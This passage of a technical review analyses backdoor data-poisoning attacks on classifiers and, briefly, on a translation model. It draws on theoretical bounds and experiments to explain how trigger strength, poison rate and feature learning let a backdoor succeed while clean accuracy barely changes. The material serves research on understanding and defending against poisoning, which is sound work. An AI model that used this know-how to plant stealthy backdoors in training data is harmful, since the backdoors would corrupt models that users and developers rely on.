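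$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(\|x_i-x\|/b)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(\|x_i-x\|/b)},\qquad K(u)=e^{-u^2/2}.$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the weight declines with distance. The classifier predicts class 1 when the estimate exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a test input from class 1 has three clean neighbours, two from class 1 at distance 1 and one from class 0 at distance 2. With $b=1$, their weights are 0.607, 0.607 and 0.135, so the estimate is 0.90. An attacker takes a training input identical to the test input, adds a trigger of strength α and labels the result 0. This poisoned example lies at distance α from the test input. It lowers the estimate to 0.52 if α = 0, 0.62 if α = 1, 0.82 if α = 2 and 0.89 if α = 3.

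The prediction is still class 1 in every case, so clean accuracy does not change. Two such poisoned examples would lower the estimate to 0.36 at α = 0, flipping the prediction, but only to 0.75 at α = 2. The effect of distance depends on the bandwidth. With $b=3$, the estimate without poison is 0.70, and a single poisoned example at α = 3 lowers it to 0.57.

### The adaptability hypothesis

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed this behaviour mathematically in classical kernel-based models and generalised it to learning models of all kinds. They hypothesise that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data has little effect on predictions for original data points far from the poisoned data. They report that their experiments with recent attacks on deep neural networks, using standard image datasets, support the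 hypothesis.

For a kernel smoother, the hypothesis that distant poison does little harm follows almost directly from the definition, because a distant example gets almost zero weight. For a neural network it has to be tested, because changing one parameter can change the output on any input, however far that input is from the example that caused the change. Experiments in which distant poison does little harm are therefore informative, but they don't establish that distance is the reason. In the linear theory, for example, a strong trigger limits the harm because the classifier needs only a small weight to detect it.

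### Bounds for a constant trigger

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived limits on a model's error based on distance from the clean data. In their setting, each training example has a probability ε of being poisoned. The attacker adds the same trigger, $\alpha v$, to every poisoned example and labels the example 0 whatever its class, so examples already in class 0 keep a correct label.

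If $f(x)$ is the true probability that a clean input $x$ belongs to class 1, and $p(x)$ is the density of clean inputs at $x$, then a model that fitted the poisoned data perfectly would estimate

$$f_{\text{poi}}(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)+\varepsilon\,p(x-\alpha v)} .$$

The term $p(x-\alpha v)$ is the density of poisoned inputs at $x$. The estimate hardly changes where this density is much smaller than the density of clean inputs.

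Wang and colleagues prove upper bounds for a broad family of error measures. For the average absolute difference between the estimated and the true probability, they reduce to

$$\text{clean error}\le\frac{R+H}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \text{triggered error}\le\frac{R+H}{\varepsilon}.$$

$R$ is the model's average error on the poisoned mixture, compared with the best predictor for that mixture. For many standard methods, it shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. $H$ is the probability that a clean input lies more than $\alpha/4$ from its class average along the trigger direction, taken for the class where this probability is larger. More data does not reduce $H$. The proof assumes that each class becomes less dense with distance from its average, and it requires a longer trigger if the trigger points along the line between the two class averages.

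The denominators differ because clean and triggered inputs make up different shares of the training set. At a poison rate of 5%, the bound on triggered error is 19 times the bound on clean error, because a model can do badly on 5% of its training data and still have a low average error.

An attacker also benefits from directions in which clean data vary little, because $H$ is smaller there. For Gaussian classes with standard deviation $s_v$ along the trigger, $H=2\Phi(-\alpha/4s_v)$, so halving $s_v$ has the same effect on $H$ as doubling the trigger strength $\alpha$. Low-variance directions have a similar advantage in Flynn and colleagues' linear theory.

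Wang and colleagues' lower bounds depend on how densely the poisoned inputs fall around the average of class 1. If that density stays well above zero, the error on clean and on triggered inputs cannot fall to zero, however much data the model has. The bound on clean error weights this density by the poison rate ε, so a higher rate reduces clean accuracy more.

These are bounds on estimated probabilities, and clean accuracy can behave differently. The table shows a simple case with 5% poison, unlimited data, two equally common classes that never overlap, and a trigger perpendicular to the difference between them. Trigger strength is in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's direction.

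| | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on clean error | above 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Actual clean error | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.003 | under 0.0001 |
| Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |

The bound is about a hundred times too high at α = 4, so it is a poor guide to the effect's size. As the trigger gets stronger, the error in probability falls steadily, but the loss of accuracy rises before it falls. At α = 0, the model gives every class 1 input a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 and still classifies them all correctly. At α = 2, poisoned examples outnumber clean ones beyond about 2.5 standard deviations along the trigger, so the model assigns the few clean class 1 inputs there to class 0. The loss peaks at just under 0.4 percentage points, near α = 2.4. That happens to be about the size of the losses Abad and colleagues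 measured, but their data and models were very different.

Wang and colleagues also work out how strong a trigger must be as the training set grows. They count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's clean error. The multiple can be 2 or more, so a successful attack may still noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

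For Gaussian classes, success requires $\alpha^2$ to grow in proportion to $\ln n$. An unpoisoned model's error shrinks as a power of $n$, and the overlap between poisoned and clean inputs has to shrink as fast. A modest increase in the strength $\alpha$ is enough, because the tail of a Gaussian falls off like $e^{-\alpha^2/32s_v^2}$ at the distance $\alpha/4$. Going from a thousand to a million training examples doubles $\ln n$ and raises the required strength by about 41%.

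If the clean data do not vary in the trigger's direction, as in the dark corner of an MNIST image, a trigger of any strength above zero succeeds in the long run. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for generative models, which produce outputs such as text instead of choosing a class. They tested it on a translation network, using the word "Brunson" as the trigger because it rarely appears in ordinary sentences. The attack worked more than 96% of the time, and the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell by only 0.3%.

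### How well the bounds match experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested a kernel smoother on simulated data from two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, with 100 training examples and a poison rate of 20%. The class means were 6 units apart horizontally, and the variance was 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They tried trigger lengths of 1, 3 and 5 at five angles and repeated each setting 20 times. Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs was lowest for vertical triggers, as the theory predicts.

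Clean error varied less with the angle, but it was higher when the trigger pointed from class 0 towards class 1. This is because such a trigger moves class 0 inputs into the middle of class 1 while they keep the label 0. The opposite trigger moves class 1 inputs towards class 0 and labels them 0, which agrees with the clean data there. A trigger's direction therefore matters for reasons beyond its variance.

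They also trained ResNet networks on images with a small square in the lower-right corner, at a poison rate of 5%. The square was 2 × 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 × 3 on CIFAR-10, and they varied its brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Brightness of the square | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, triggered inputs assigned to the target | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
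| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, triggered inputs assigned to the target | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

The trend agrees with the theory and with Flynn and colleagues' finding that stronger triggers do less harm. The size of the accuracy loss is harder to explain. Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost only 2.4 points on MNIST when 5% of the labels were wrong and there was no trigger, whereas here a much more flexible network falls about 17 points short of its best result. The paper's table omits the accuracy of unpoisoned networks and the spread between runs, so training problems could be part of the cause. The MNIST result also shows the limits of the long-run theorem. With unlimited data, a square of brightness 1 in an otherwise black corner should be enough to preserve clean accuracy, but in practice it gave the worst clean accuracy.

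On CIFAR-10, brightness is a doubtful measure of trigger strength. The squares replaced the original pixels, so a square of brightness 1 is almost black and differs greatly from a bright background. Raising the brightness to 30 brings it closer to the pixels of many photographs. If the experiment worked as described, the CIFAR-10 trend does not clearly test the effect of distance from the clean data.

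### Memorisation capacity

Even if poisoned examples are far from clean ones, a model can treat the two differently only if it is flexible enough. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this flexibility with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. They assume that training chooses from a fixed set of classifiers, one of which, $h^*$, labels every clean input correctly.

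The memorisation capacity of a collection of classifiers is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs whose labels can be chosen freely without changing the labels of clean inputs. For each of the $2^k$ ways to label every set +1 or −1, the collection must contain a classifier that assigns those labels and agrees with $h^*$ on a clean input with probability 1. The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the collection can label in every possible way.

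Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the triggered inputs can make up one of these sets. If the capacity for such sets is zero, no attack can succeed by their definition, which requires, among other things, that some classifier fit all the clean and poisoned training examples without error.

Linear classifiers often have spare capacity. If inputs have $d$ numbers but clean inputs vary in only $s$ directions, this spare capacity is at least $d-s$. In MNIST, the weight on a corner pixel that is always dark doesn't affect the score of any clean digit, so it can serve the trigger instead. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a randomly chosen trigger direction also works, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

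The capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, if clean inputs can fall anywhere in a convex region around the origin. Any tilt of the boundary then changes the predictions for a wedge of clean inputs. But the capacity can be above zero even when clean data fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum's counterexample is a learner on the interval from 0 to 1 whose classifiers may switch label up to $d$ times. If the true classifier switches $s$ times, the learner can memorise at least $\lfloor(d-s)/2\rfloor$ isolated points, because each point uses two switches.

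### When the model cannot fit both tasks

A model without spare capacity has to make mistakes on clean inputs, on triggered inputs, or on both. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc, the correct boundary is a line through its centre, and the poison rate is 5%. The poisoned examples are labelled +1 but form a small cluster on the class −1 side, in a direction 6° from the boundary. Rotating the line by 6° fits the whole cluster but misclassifies 3.3% of clean inputs. These are about 3.2% of the training set, less than the 5% that is poisoned, so the rotated line makes the fewest training mistakes and clean accuracy falls by 3.3 points. If the cluster is 20° from the boundary, fitting it would misclassify 11.1% of clean inputs, so the line stays where it was, the attack fails, and clean accuracy does not change.

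The damage in such cases has a limit. The correct classifier makes no mistakes on clean training examples and at worst gets every poisoned one wrong. A classifier that minimises training mistakes can do no worse overall, so it must fit at least one poisoned example for each clean example it gets wrong. At a poison rate of 5%, it can misclassify at most 5.3% of the clean training examples. With enough data, about the same limit applies to clean test inputs. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the logistic loss, because minimising that loss may mean making many small mistakes to avoid a few very large ones.

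Limits on a model's weights can also remove its spare capacity. Manoj and Blum show this for linear classifiers whose weights can be no larger than needed to separate the clean classes by a set margin. If the trigger's length is at most the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input, and the training set contains enough clean and poisoned examples, no allowed classifier fits all of them with that margin. The theorem does not determine whether the clean or the poisoned examples fit badly.

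A large neural network presumably has plenty of spare capacity, so this theory does not predict a loss of clean accuracy. Small losses are still consistent with it, because Manoj and Blum guarantee only that clean error stays below a chosen limit if there are enough clean examples. An unpoisoned model has the same guarantee, and two models with clean accuracies of 93.7% and 93.4% can both satisfy it. The number of poisoned examples Manoj and Blum require does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poison rate can be tiny in a large training set. Wang and colleagues' results assume a fixed poison rate and leave open what happens as it approaches zero.

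### Clean inputs that already carry the trigger

Some clean inputs happen to contain something like the trigger. If the trigger is a white square, for example, a photograph may have a patch of snow or a bright window in the same place. If the backdoor works on such an image, the model assigns it to the target class and clean accuracy falls.

According to *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), a sensible attack should have at least as many poisoned examples with the trigger as clean examples that carry it by accident. At a poison rate of 5%, there are 19 clean examples for every poisoned one, so inputs that naturally carry the trigger should be at least 19 times rarer than the same kind of input without it. If they are more common, correct labels outnumber poisoned ones wherever the trigger appears, and a flexible model will tend to keep the correct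 labels. The attack then fails but does little harm to clean accuracy.

Clean-image backdoors are the limiting case, in which the poisoned images are at zero distance from the clean ones. The attacker changes only labels, and the trigger is a property that some images already have, such as snow in the background. Any test image with snow therefore activates the backdoor.

The cost in clean accuracy follows from the attacker's success. If a share $q$ of clean inputs has the property and belongs to other classes, the model originally classifies a fraction $a$ of them correctly, and the attack succeeds on a fraction $s$, then clean accuracy falls by at least

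$$q\,\big(a-(1-s)\big).$$

With $q=5\%$, $a=0.93$ and $s=0.95$, the loss is at least 4.4 points. If an attacker relabels every training image that has the property, the poison rate equals $q$, so a highly successful attack lowers clean accuracy by nearly as many percentage points as the poison rate. Relabelling only 60% of these images may be enough, because most of their labels would still be wrong. The poison rate would then be 3%, but accuracy would fall by the same amount. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) requires a backdoor attack to leave performance on clean inputs largely unchanged, which an attack based on a common property would not do.

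A rare property used as a trigger lowers clean accuracy less but gives the model fewer examples to learn from. If 0.5% of 50,000 training images have the property, the attacker can relabel only 250 images, and errors on clean inputs with that property lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Accidental activation cannot explain every small loss, such as those Gu and colleagues saw on MNIST with a trigger that no clean digit contains.

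### Distances that change during training

The kernel smoother measures distance in a fixed way, which is a serious limitation for images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adding a white 3 × 3 square moves an MNIST digit a distance of $\sqrt9=3$. Two digits with opposite brightness in 100 pixels are 10 apart. A triggered 7 is therefore likely to be closer to the original 7 than most other 7s are. A kernel smoother with a bandwidth of 5 would give the poisoned example 84% of the weight of an exact copy, so its wrong label would affect clean 7s almost as much as plain label noise would. Gu and colleagues' network learned the backdoor with very little loss of clean accuracy, so it must have separated triggered from clean digits in some way that raw pixel distance does not capture.

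Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting $x$ stand for the output of a network's feature layers instead of the raw image. Their bounds then apply to distances within that representation, but only if it is fixed before the poisoned data is added. In ordinary training, the poisoned examples help shape the representation, which can change how far apart the triggered and clean inputs are. Similarly, Manoj and Blum prove that a suitable classifier exists in a fixed collection, but they don't explain how gradient descent would find it or what features it would learn on the way.

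Fixed-feature training comes closest to meeting these assumptions, but Abad and colleagues' mostly frozen networks still lost clean accuracy. Changes to the representation therefore cannot be the only cause of such losses.

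## What happens when the network learns the trigger as a feature

A network that changes its internal representation during training can build a detector for the trigger. A model with fixed features (a setting also called lazy training) can use only the features it already has. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares the two cases in a model small enough to solve exactly, and finds that a detector lets the attacker use a much weaker trigger with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

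### A neuron with one trainable feature

Their data consist of two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes examples from class +1, adds $\alpha v$ to each and relabels them −1. Seddik and Seddik state the poisoned fraction as a share of the source class, which is half of the training set, so their fraction is 2ε when ε is the poisoned share of the whole set.

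Their model, which they call a quadratic neuron, gives each input the score

$$f(x)=c+w^\top x+\tfrac12\,\beta\,(u^\top x)^2$$

and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The number $c$ is an adjustable threshold, which Flynn and colleagues' linear model lacks, and $w^\top x$ is an ordinary linear classifier. The last term measures the input along a feature direction $u$, squares the result and multiplies it by half the curvature β. The length of $u$ is set so that $u^\top x$ has a variance of 1 within each class. Training minimises the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label. Forcing β to be zero leaves a linear classifier, which stands in for fixed-feature training.

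Without poison, the squared term $(u^\top x)^2$ carries no information about the label. The two class averages lie equally far from zero on opposite sides, so the term has the same distribution in both classes, and least squares sets β to zero.

Poison breaks this symmetry. Suppose that $u$ points along the trigger, that the trigger is perpendicular to the class difference, and that the trigger shifts an input by $A$ standard deviations of the clean data. (In general, $A=\alpha T$ with $T=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, and "perpendicular" also takes account of the covariance.) The average of $(u^\top x)^2$ is 1 for clean inputs and $A^2+1$ for poisoned ones. All the poisoned examples have the label −1, so a large square now predicts class −1, and β becomes negative. For a small poison rate,

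$$\beta\approx-\varepsilon\,\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}\,A^2 .$$

An unpoisoned model has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(S)$, where $S$ is the distance from each class average to the model's decision boundary, in standard deviations.

If $u$ is perpendicular to the trigger, the neuron can't detect it and β stays at exactly zero. A randomly chosen direction in $d$ dimensions typically has only $1/\sqrt d$ of the largest possible overlap with the trigger, or about 1/28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. A neuron frozen in a random direction therefore behaves almost like the linear classifier.

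For the feature-learning case, Seddik and Seddik set $u$ to the direction with the largest possible overlap,

$$u^\star=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}} .$$

Full alignment with the trigger is an assumption about where training would end up. It was tested by training $w$, β, $c$ and $u$ jointly using Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, at ε = 5% and $S=1.5$. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap for a trigger of $A=4$, but only 64% at $A=16$. Training therefore finds the trigger, but full alignment describes the learned direction well only for weaker triggers. The learned direction's attack success rate was still within 3 percentage points of the best that any choice of $u$ could achieve.

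### How strong the trigger must be

In the linear classifier, the weight along the trigger grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\alpha$ when the poison rate $\varepsilon$ is small. The trigger shifts a test input by $\alpha$ in that direction, so the score changes in proportion to $\varepsilon\alpha^2$. The quadratic neuron's curvature is proportional to $\varepsilon\alpha^2$ and is multiplied by the square of the shift, so its score changes in proportion to $\varepsilon\alpha^4$. To get the same success rate with less poison, an attacker must keep $\varepsilon\alpha^2$ constant against the linear model, which means the trigger strength $\alpha$ scales as $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$. Against the feature-learning model, the attacker must keep $\varepsilon\alpha^4$ constant, so $\alpha$ scales as $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$.

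For rare poison and strong triggers, Seddik and Seddik derive the attack success rates

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon A^2}{1+\varepsilon A^2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon A^4}{2+\varepsilon A^4}\right)$$

for the linear and the feature-learning model. With $S=1.5$, a success rate of 90% at ε = 1% takes a trigger of about 17.7 standard deviations in the linear model and 5.0 in the other. With a hundredth of that poison, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong (177), while the feature-learning model needs one only about three times as strong (15.8). Both success rates level off at the same ceiling, $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$, which is 98.5% here.

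Partial alignment is enough to give the neuron most of this advantage. The quadratic route becomes better for the attacker once the overlap exceeds roughly $(2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ of its maximum, or 32% at ε = 0.5%. The required overlap shrinks as poison gets rarer.

In both models, the required α is proportional to $1/T$. $T$ is large when clean data vary little along the trigger, so the attacker needs the smallest α in low-variance directions, as in Flynn and colleagues' theory. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their text, but that contradicts their formula.

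### Opposite shifts in the two classes

Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy changes only at second order in the poison rate, with or without feature learning. Relabelling makes class −1 more common in the training set, and the trained model becomes slightly more inclined to predict it. Clean inputs from class +1, the source class, lose some of their margin, and clean inputs from class −1 gain the same amount. When the trigger is perpendicular to the class difference, this shift is about

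$$\frac{2\varepsilon(1+S^2)}{S}$$

standard deviations. The formula does not contain the trigger strength, and the shift is the same at α = 0, where the poison is plain label noise. At first order, then, the shift comes from the changed labels and not from the trigger.

Suppose the margin $S$ is 2, which gives each class an accuracy of $\Phi(2)=97.72\%$ without poison. A poison rate of 2% shifts the margins by about 0.1. Accuracy on the target class rises to $\Phi(2.1)=98.21\%$, a gain of about 0.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the source class falls to $\Phi(1.9)=97.13\%$, a loss of about 0.6 points. The average falls by only 0.05 points. Doubling the shift to 0.2 raises target accuracy by 0.9 points and lowers source accuracy by 1.3 points, so the average falls by 0.22 points, four times as much.

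The changes nearly cancel because, with unlimited data, the unpoisoned classifier is already the best possible one for these two classes. Its accuracy is at a smooth maximum, so a small shift in any direction lowers it very little. The near-cancellation also requires the test set to have the same class balance as the clean training data. If 80% of test inputs came from the source class, the same shift of 0.1 would lower average accuracy by about 0.38 points instead of 0.05.

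A stable average can thus hide opposite changes in individual classes, but those changes don't always go in the direction this theory predicts. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector, the target class lost 12 points when it should have gained. That detector had three classes and learned many features at once, so something other than a shifted threshold must have caused most of the loss.

### Where trigger strength still matters

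This result seems to conflict with Flynn and colleagues' linear theory, in which clean accuracy can depend noticeably on trigger strength. The two theories assume different amounts of data. In the linear theory, wrong labels harm accuracy through the noise floor. Seddik and Seddik's theory has no noise floor because they minimise the population loss, the average over infinitely many examples. With finite data, the classifier starts somewhat below peak accuracy, and a poison rate of ε can change accuracy by an amount proportional to ε.

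Even with unlimited data, trigger strength has a second-order effect on clean accuracy. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points for ε = 2.5% and $S=1.5$, where an unpoisoned model scores 93.3%. Seddik and Seddik do not tabulate these values, but the values follow from the exact weights in their appendix.

| Trigger strength $A$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
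| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Feature learning, $u=u^\star$ | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Both models lose the most accuracy at intermediate trigger strengths. Flynn and colleagues' equations also produce the linear model's dip without a noise floor. The feature-learning model regains accuracy at much weaker triggers than the linear one because squaring separates triggered from clean inputs more sharply. At $A=5$, β is −0.093, so the squared term lowers the score of an average triggered input by about 1.16, enough to change its class, but lowers the score of an average clean input by only about 0.05.

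In this theory, learning the trigger as a feature reduces the damage to clean accuracy once the trigger is reasonably strong. That conclusion can't be applied directly to deep networks. In the theory, the neuron's squared term has no other use, since β is zero without poison, so using it to detect the trigger doesn't displace any other function. In a real network, the units that learn to detect the trigger might otherwise have helped to recognise clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' experiment with strengthened neurons suggests that the two functions do overlap.

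### Tests of the quadratic neuron

Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on synthetic Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For the image collections, they estimated the class averages and covariance, then drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points from Gaussian distributions with those values. The main experiments therefore used Gaussian imitations of the images. The trigger was the direction in which the data vary most, which is the hardest choice for the attacker according to their formula.

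They varied the poison rate from 0.5% to 18% and searched for the trigger strength that gave an attack success rate of 60% or 90%. On all four datasets, the required strength fell as the poison rate rose, roughly as predicted, with exponents close to −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and −1/2 for the linear model. They also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and the attack needed a weaker trigger with feature learning at every poison rate.

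The next table gives the range of their clean accuracies over nine combinations of poison rate (0.5, 1 and 2.5%) and strength (α = 1, 3 and 5), and their attack success rates at α = 3.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy: feature learning / fixed features | Attack success at ε = 0.5%: feature learning / fixed features | Attack success at ε = 2.5%: feature learning / fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 92–93% | 30% / 14% | 67% / 43% |
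| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 99% / 10% | 100% / 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–72% / 65–66% | 97% / 28% | 100% / 93% |

Clean accuracy barely changes with the poison rate or the trigger strength. But there are no results for unpoisoned models, so a loss already present at 0.5% poison would not show up. The figures are also rounded to whole percentages, which could hide the losses of less than one point that the theory predicts in this range. A breakdown by class would be a more sensitive test, because the predicted changes in each class are larger than the change in the average.

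According to the theory, both models should have a clean accuracy of about $\Phi(S)$ at such low poison rates, but on MNIST one reached 97% and the other 85%. This gap suggests that the two setups differed in more than the squared term. If so, the gap in attack success may not be due to the curvature alone either.

### Learning the trigger alongside other features

A network has to learn the trigger together with the features that classify clean inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyses this process in a two-layer network. Each image in the paper's model has $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains one of $K$ mutually perpendicular feature vectors, multiplied by the image's class label, +1 or −1. Another contains strong random noise, and the rest are background patches with weaker noise. The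 attacker replaces a background patch in some images with the trigger, a fixed vector $v$, and changes the labels of those images to the target class.

The network takes the dot product of each of its $C$ filters with every patch. It passes each result through a function that is cubic near zero and linear further out, then sums the outputs to get a score. Gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts only the filters.

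At each step, clean examples push the filters towards the features they contain. A poisoned example still contains a feature of its original class but has the wrong label, so it pushes the filters away from that feature. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so the net push towards the features is $1-2\varepsilon$ times what it would be on untouched data. In the linear theory, wrong labels multiply the benign alignment by the same factor. The poisoned examples also push the filters towards $v$. As the network learns $v$, the loss on these examples falls, and they push less against the useful features.

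Li and Liu's theorem on clean error needs several conditions:

- The features all have length 1, and they and the trigger are mutually perpendicular.
- The number of filters grows like $\log d$, and $nP^2K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$, where $n$ is the number of training images.
- The initial filter weights are small, the main noise lies within set limits, and $n$ is large enough for the network to learn every feature.
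- The number of poisoned images is a vanishing share of $n$, and the trigger is at least about as long as a feature but no longer than the order of the main noise.
- The poison rate times the squared length of the trigger is much larger than $1/K$.

Under these conditions, a network that trains for long enough on the poisoned data has, with high probability, a clean accuracy of at least

$$1-O\!\left(\frac{nP^2KC}{\mathrm{poly}(d)}\right),$$

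where $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is an unspecified power of $d$. The guarantee for a network trained on clean data has exactly the same form, and the required number of training steps is of the same order. The poisoned network also reaches an attack success rate with the same kind of bound.

Equal bounds do not imply equal accuracies, because the $O$ notation hides constant factors that could differ between the two networks. The theorem also assumes that the poison rate ε tends to zero as the training set grows, so any loss proportional to ε tends to zero too. The theorem therefore can't rule out a loss of half a percentage point at a fixed poison rate of 5%.

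Some of the theorem's conditions are far from what holds in practice. With 1,000 images, 10 patches and 10 features, $nP^2K$ is a million, so taken literally, each patch would need far more than $10^{12}$ numbers, while an entire MNIST image has 784. The last condition also requires many features. With 1% of the images poisoned and a trigger the same length as a feature, $K$ must be well above 100. The theorem is best read as a proof that a network can learn the trigger and the useful features together under these conditions.

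Li and Liu experimented on two-class versions of MNIST (0 and 5) and CIFAR-10 (airplane and bird). On MNIST, with 10,000 training images, clean accuracy was 99.73% at 1% poison and 99.84% at 10%. With 2,000 images, it was 99.25% and 99.09% at the same rates. The test set has about 1,870 images, so the larger change amounts to three images. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 training images affected accuracy more than any change in the poison rate.

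In a more informative experiment, Li and Liu varied the trigger's visibility by blending the patch with the original pixels at five mixing weights. They used 6,000 training images and 10% poison. A weight of 1 gives the full trigger, and a weight of 0 leaves the image unaltered, so the poison is just label noise.

| Mixing weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 99.52% | 99.57% | 99.52% | 99.63% | 99.68% |
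| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 86.20% | 88.60% | 89.25% | 87.60% | 89.10% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 2.9 points higher with the full trigger than with the same share of wrong labels and no trigger. This comparison, which Granziol and Flynn did not make, supports the idea that a visible trigger protects a deep network from wrong labels. The evidence is not strong, since the table gives one value per setting and the results are uneven, with a drop at 0.75. On MNIST, the corresponding gain is three test images, but 10% wrong labels had reduced accuracy so little there that the trigger could recover almost nothing.

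Li and Liu also mapped their networks' internal representations of CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions. Triggered images fell outside the cluster of clean images of the target class, although the network gave both the same label. It had apparently learned a separate route to that label, much as the quadratic neuron does. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a way to locate such a route in a trained network, by averaging a chosen layer's representations of a set of images with the trigger and subtracting the average for the same images without it. If clean inputs also vary a lot along the resulting direction, the detector will probably affect them too.

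### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

In these theories, we know in advance which vector is the trigger and which are the useful features, but a training algorithm receives only images and labels. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

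Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify photographs of other things as cats when they contained a hat. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so nothing obvious would lead a detector to flag it. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make a model predict "tennis ball", even though nobody had altered the training data. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

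Li and Liu object that triggers and natural misleading features are essentially different, because the poisoned examples in a dirty-label attack have wrong labels, are few in number, and come only from classes other than the target. But recognising a wrong label requires knowing the right one, which is itself an assumption about the data. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument leaves out the information available to someone who can check the labels of a dirty-label training set, so it is most convincing for clean-label poisoning, as in the hat example.

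Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature, in their definition, is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having cat ears or a red square. They define $g(k)$ as a model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ other such examples. The strength of the feature is then

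$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more example. (This is not the same as trigger strength α.) To estimate it, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. If some natural feature turned out to be stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

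A strong trigger in this sense does not have to stand out inside the network. *BAN* (2024), which describes a method for detecting backdoored models, reports that the features of the simple BadNets trigger are less prominent than those of several newer attacks and harder to separate from benign features, even though the BadNets attack succeeded 99.71% of the time. More importantly for clean accuracy, Khaddaj and colleagues' definition covers only the effect of training examples on inputs that have the feature, so the strongest feature in a dataset could leave all other inputs unaffected.

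Their argument also shows why it is too vague to ask whether a trigger "harms" the features a model has learned or "adds" a new one. A model that associates hats with cats will do better on test photographs if cats wear hats there as often as in training, and worse if dogs wear them too. An artificial trigger that never occurs in clean inputs can't directly help or harm accuracy in this way, so its effect on clean accuracy has to come from what accompanies it, such as changed labels, lost examples, or changes to the features the model uses on clean inputs.

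Whether poisoning raises or lowers accuracy on clean inputs also depends on the training set used for comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that some defences assume poisoned examples never improve clean accuracy, and that clean-label attacks can violate this assumption. A correctly labelled cat photograph with a trigger in the corner still shows a cat, so adding it to a training set may improve clean accuracy, even if the same photograph without the trigger would have improved it more.

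## Patterns tied to whole classes that replace useful features

Clean accuracy can fall from 94% to about 15% when every training image carries a small pattern specific to its class, even if every label is correct. All the cats might share one pattern and all the dogs another. The pattern alone then predicts the training label, so a network can fit the whole training set without learning what a cat looks like. Researchers call the pattern a shortcut when the network uses it instead of features that work on clean inputs.

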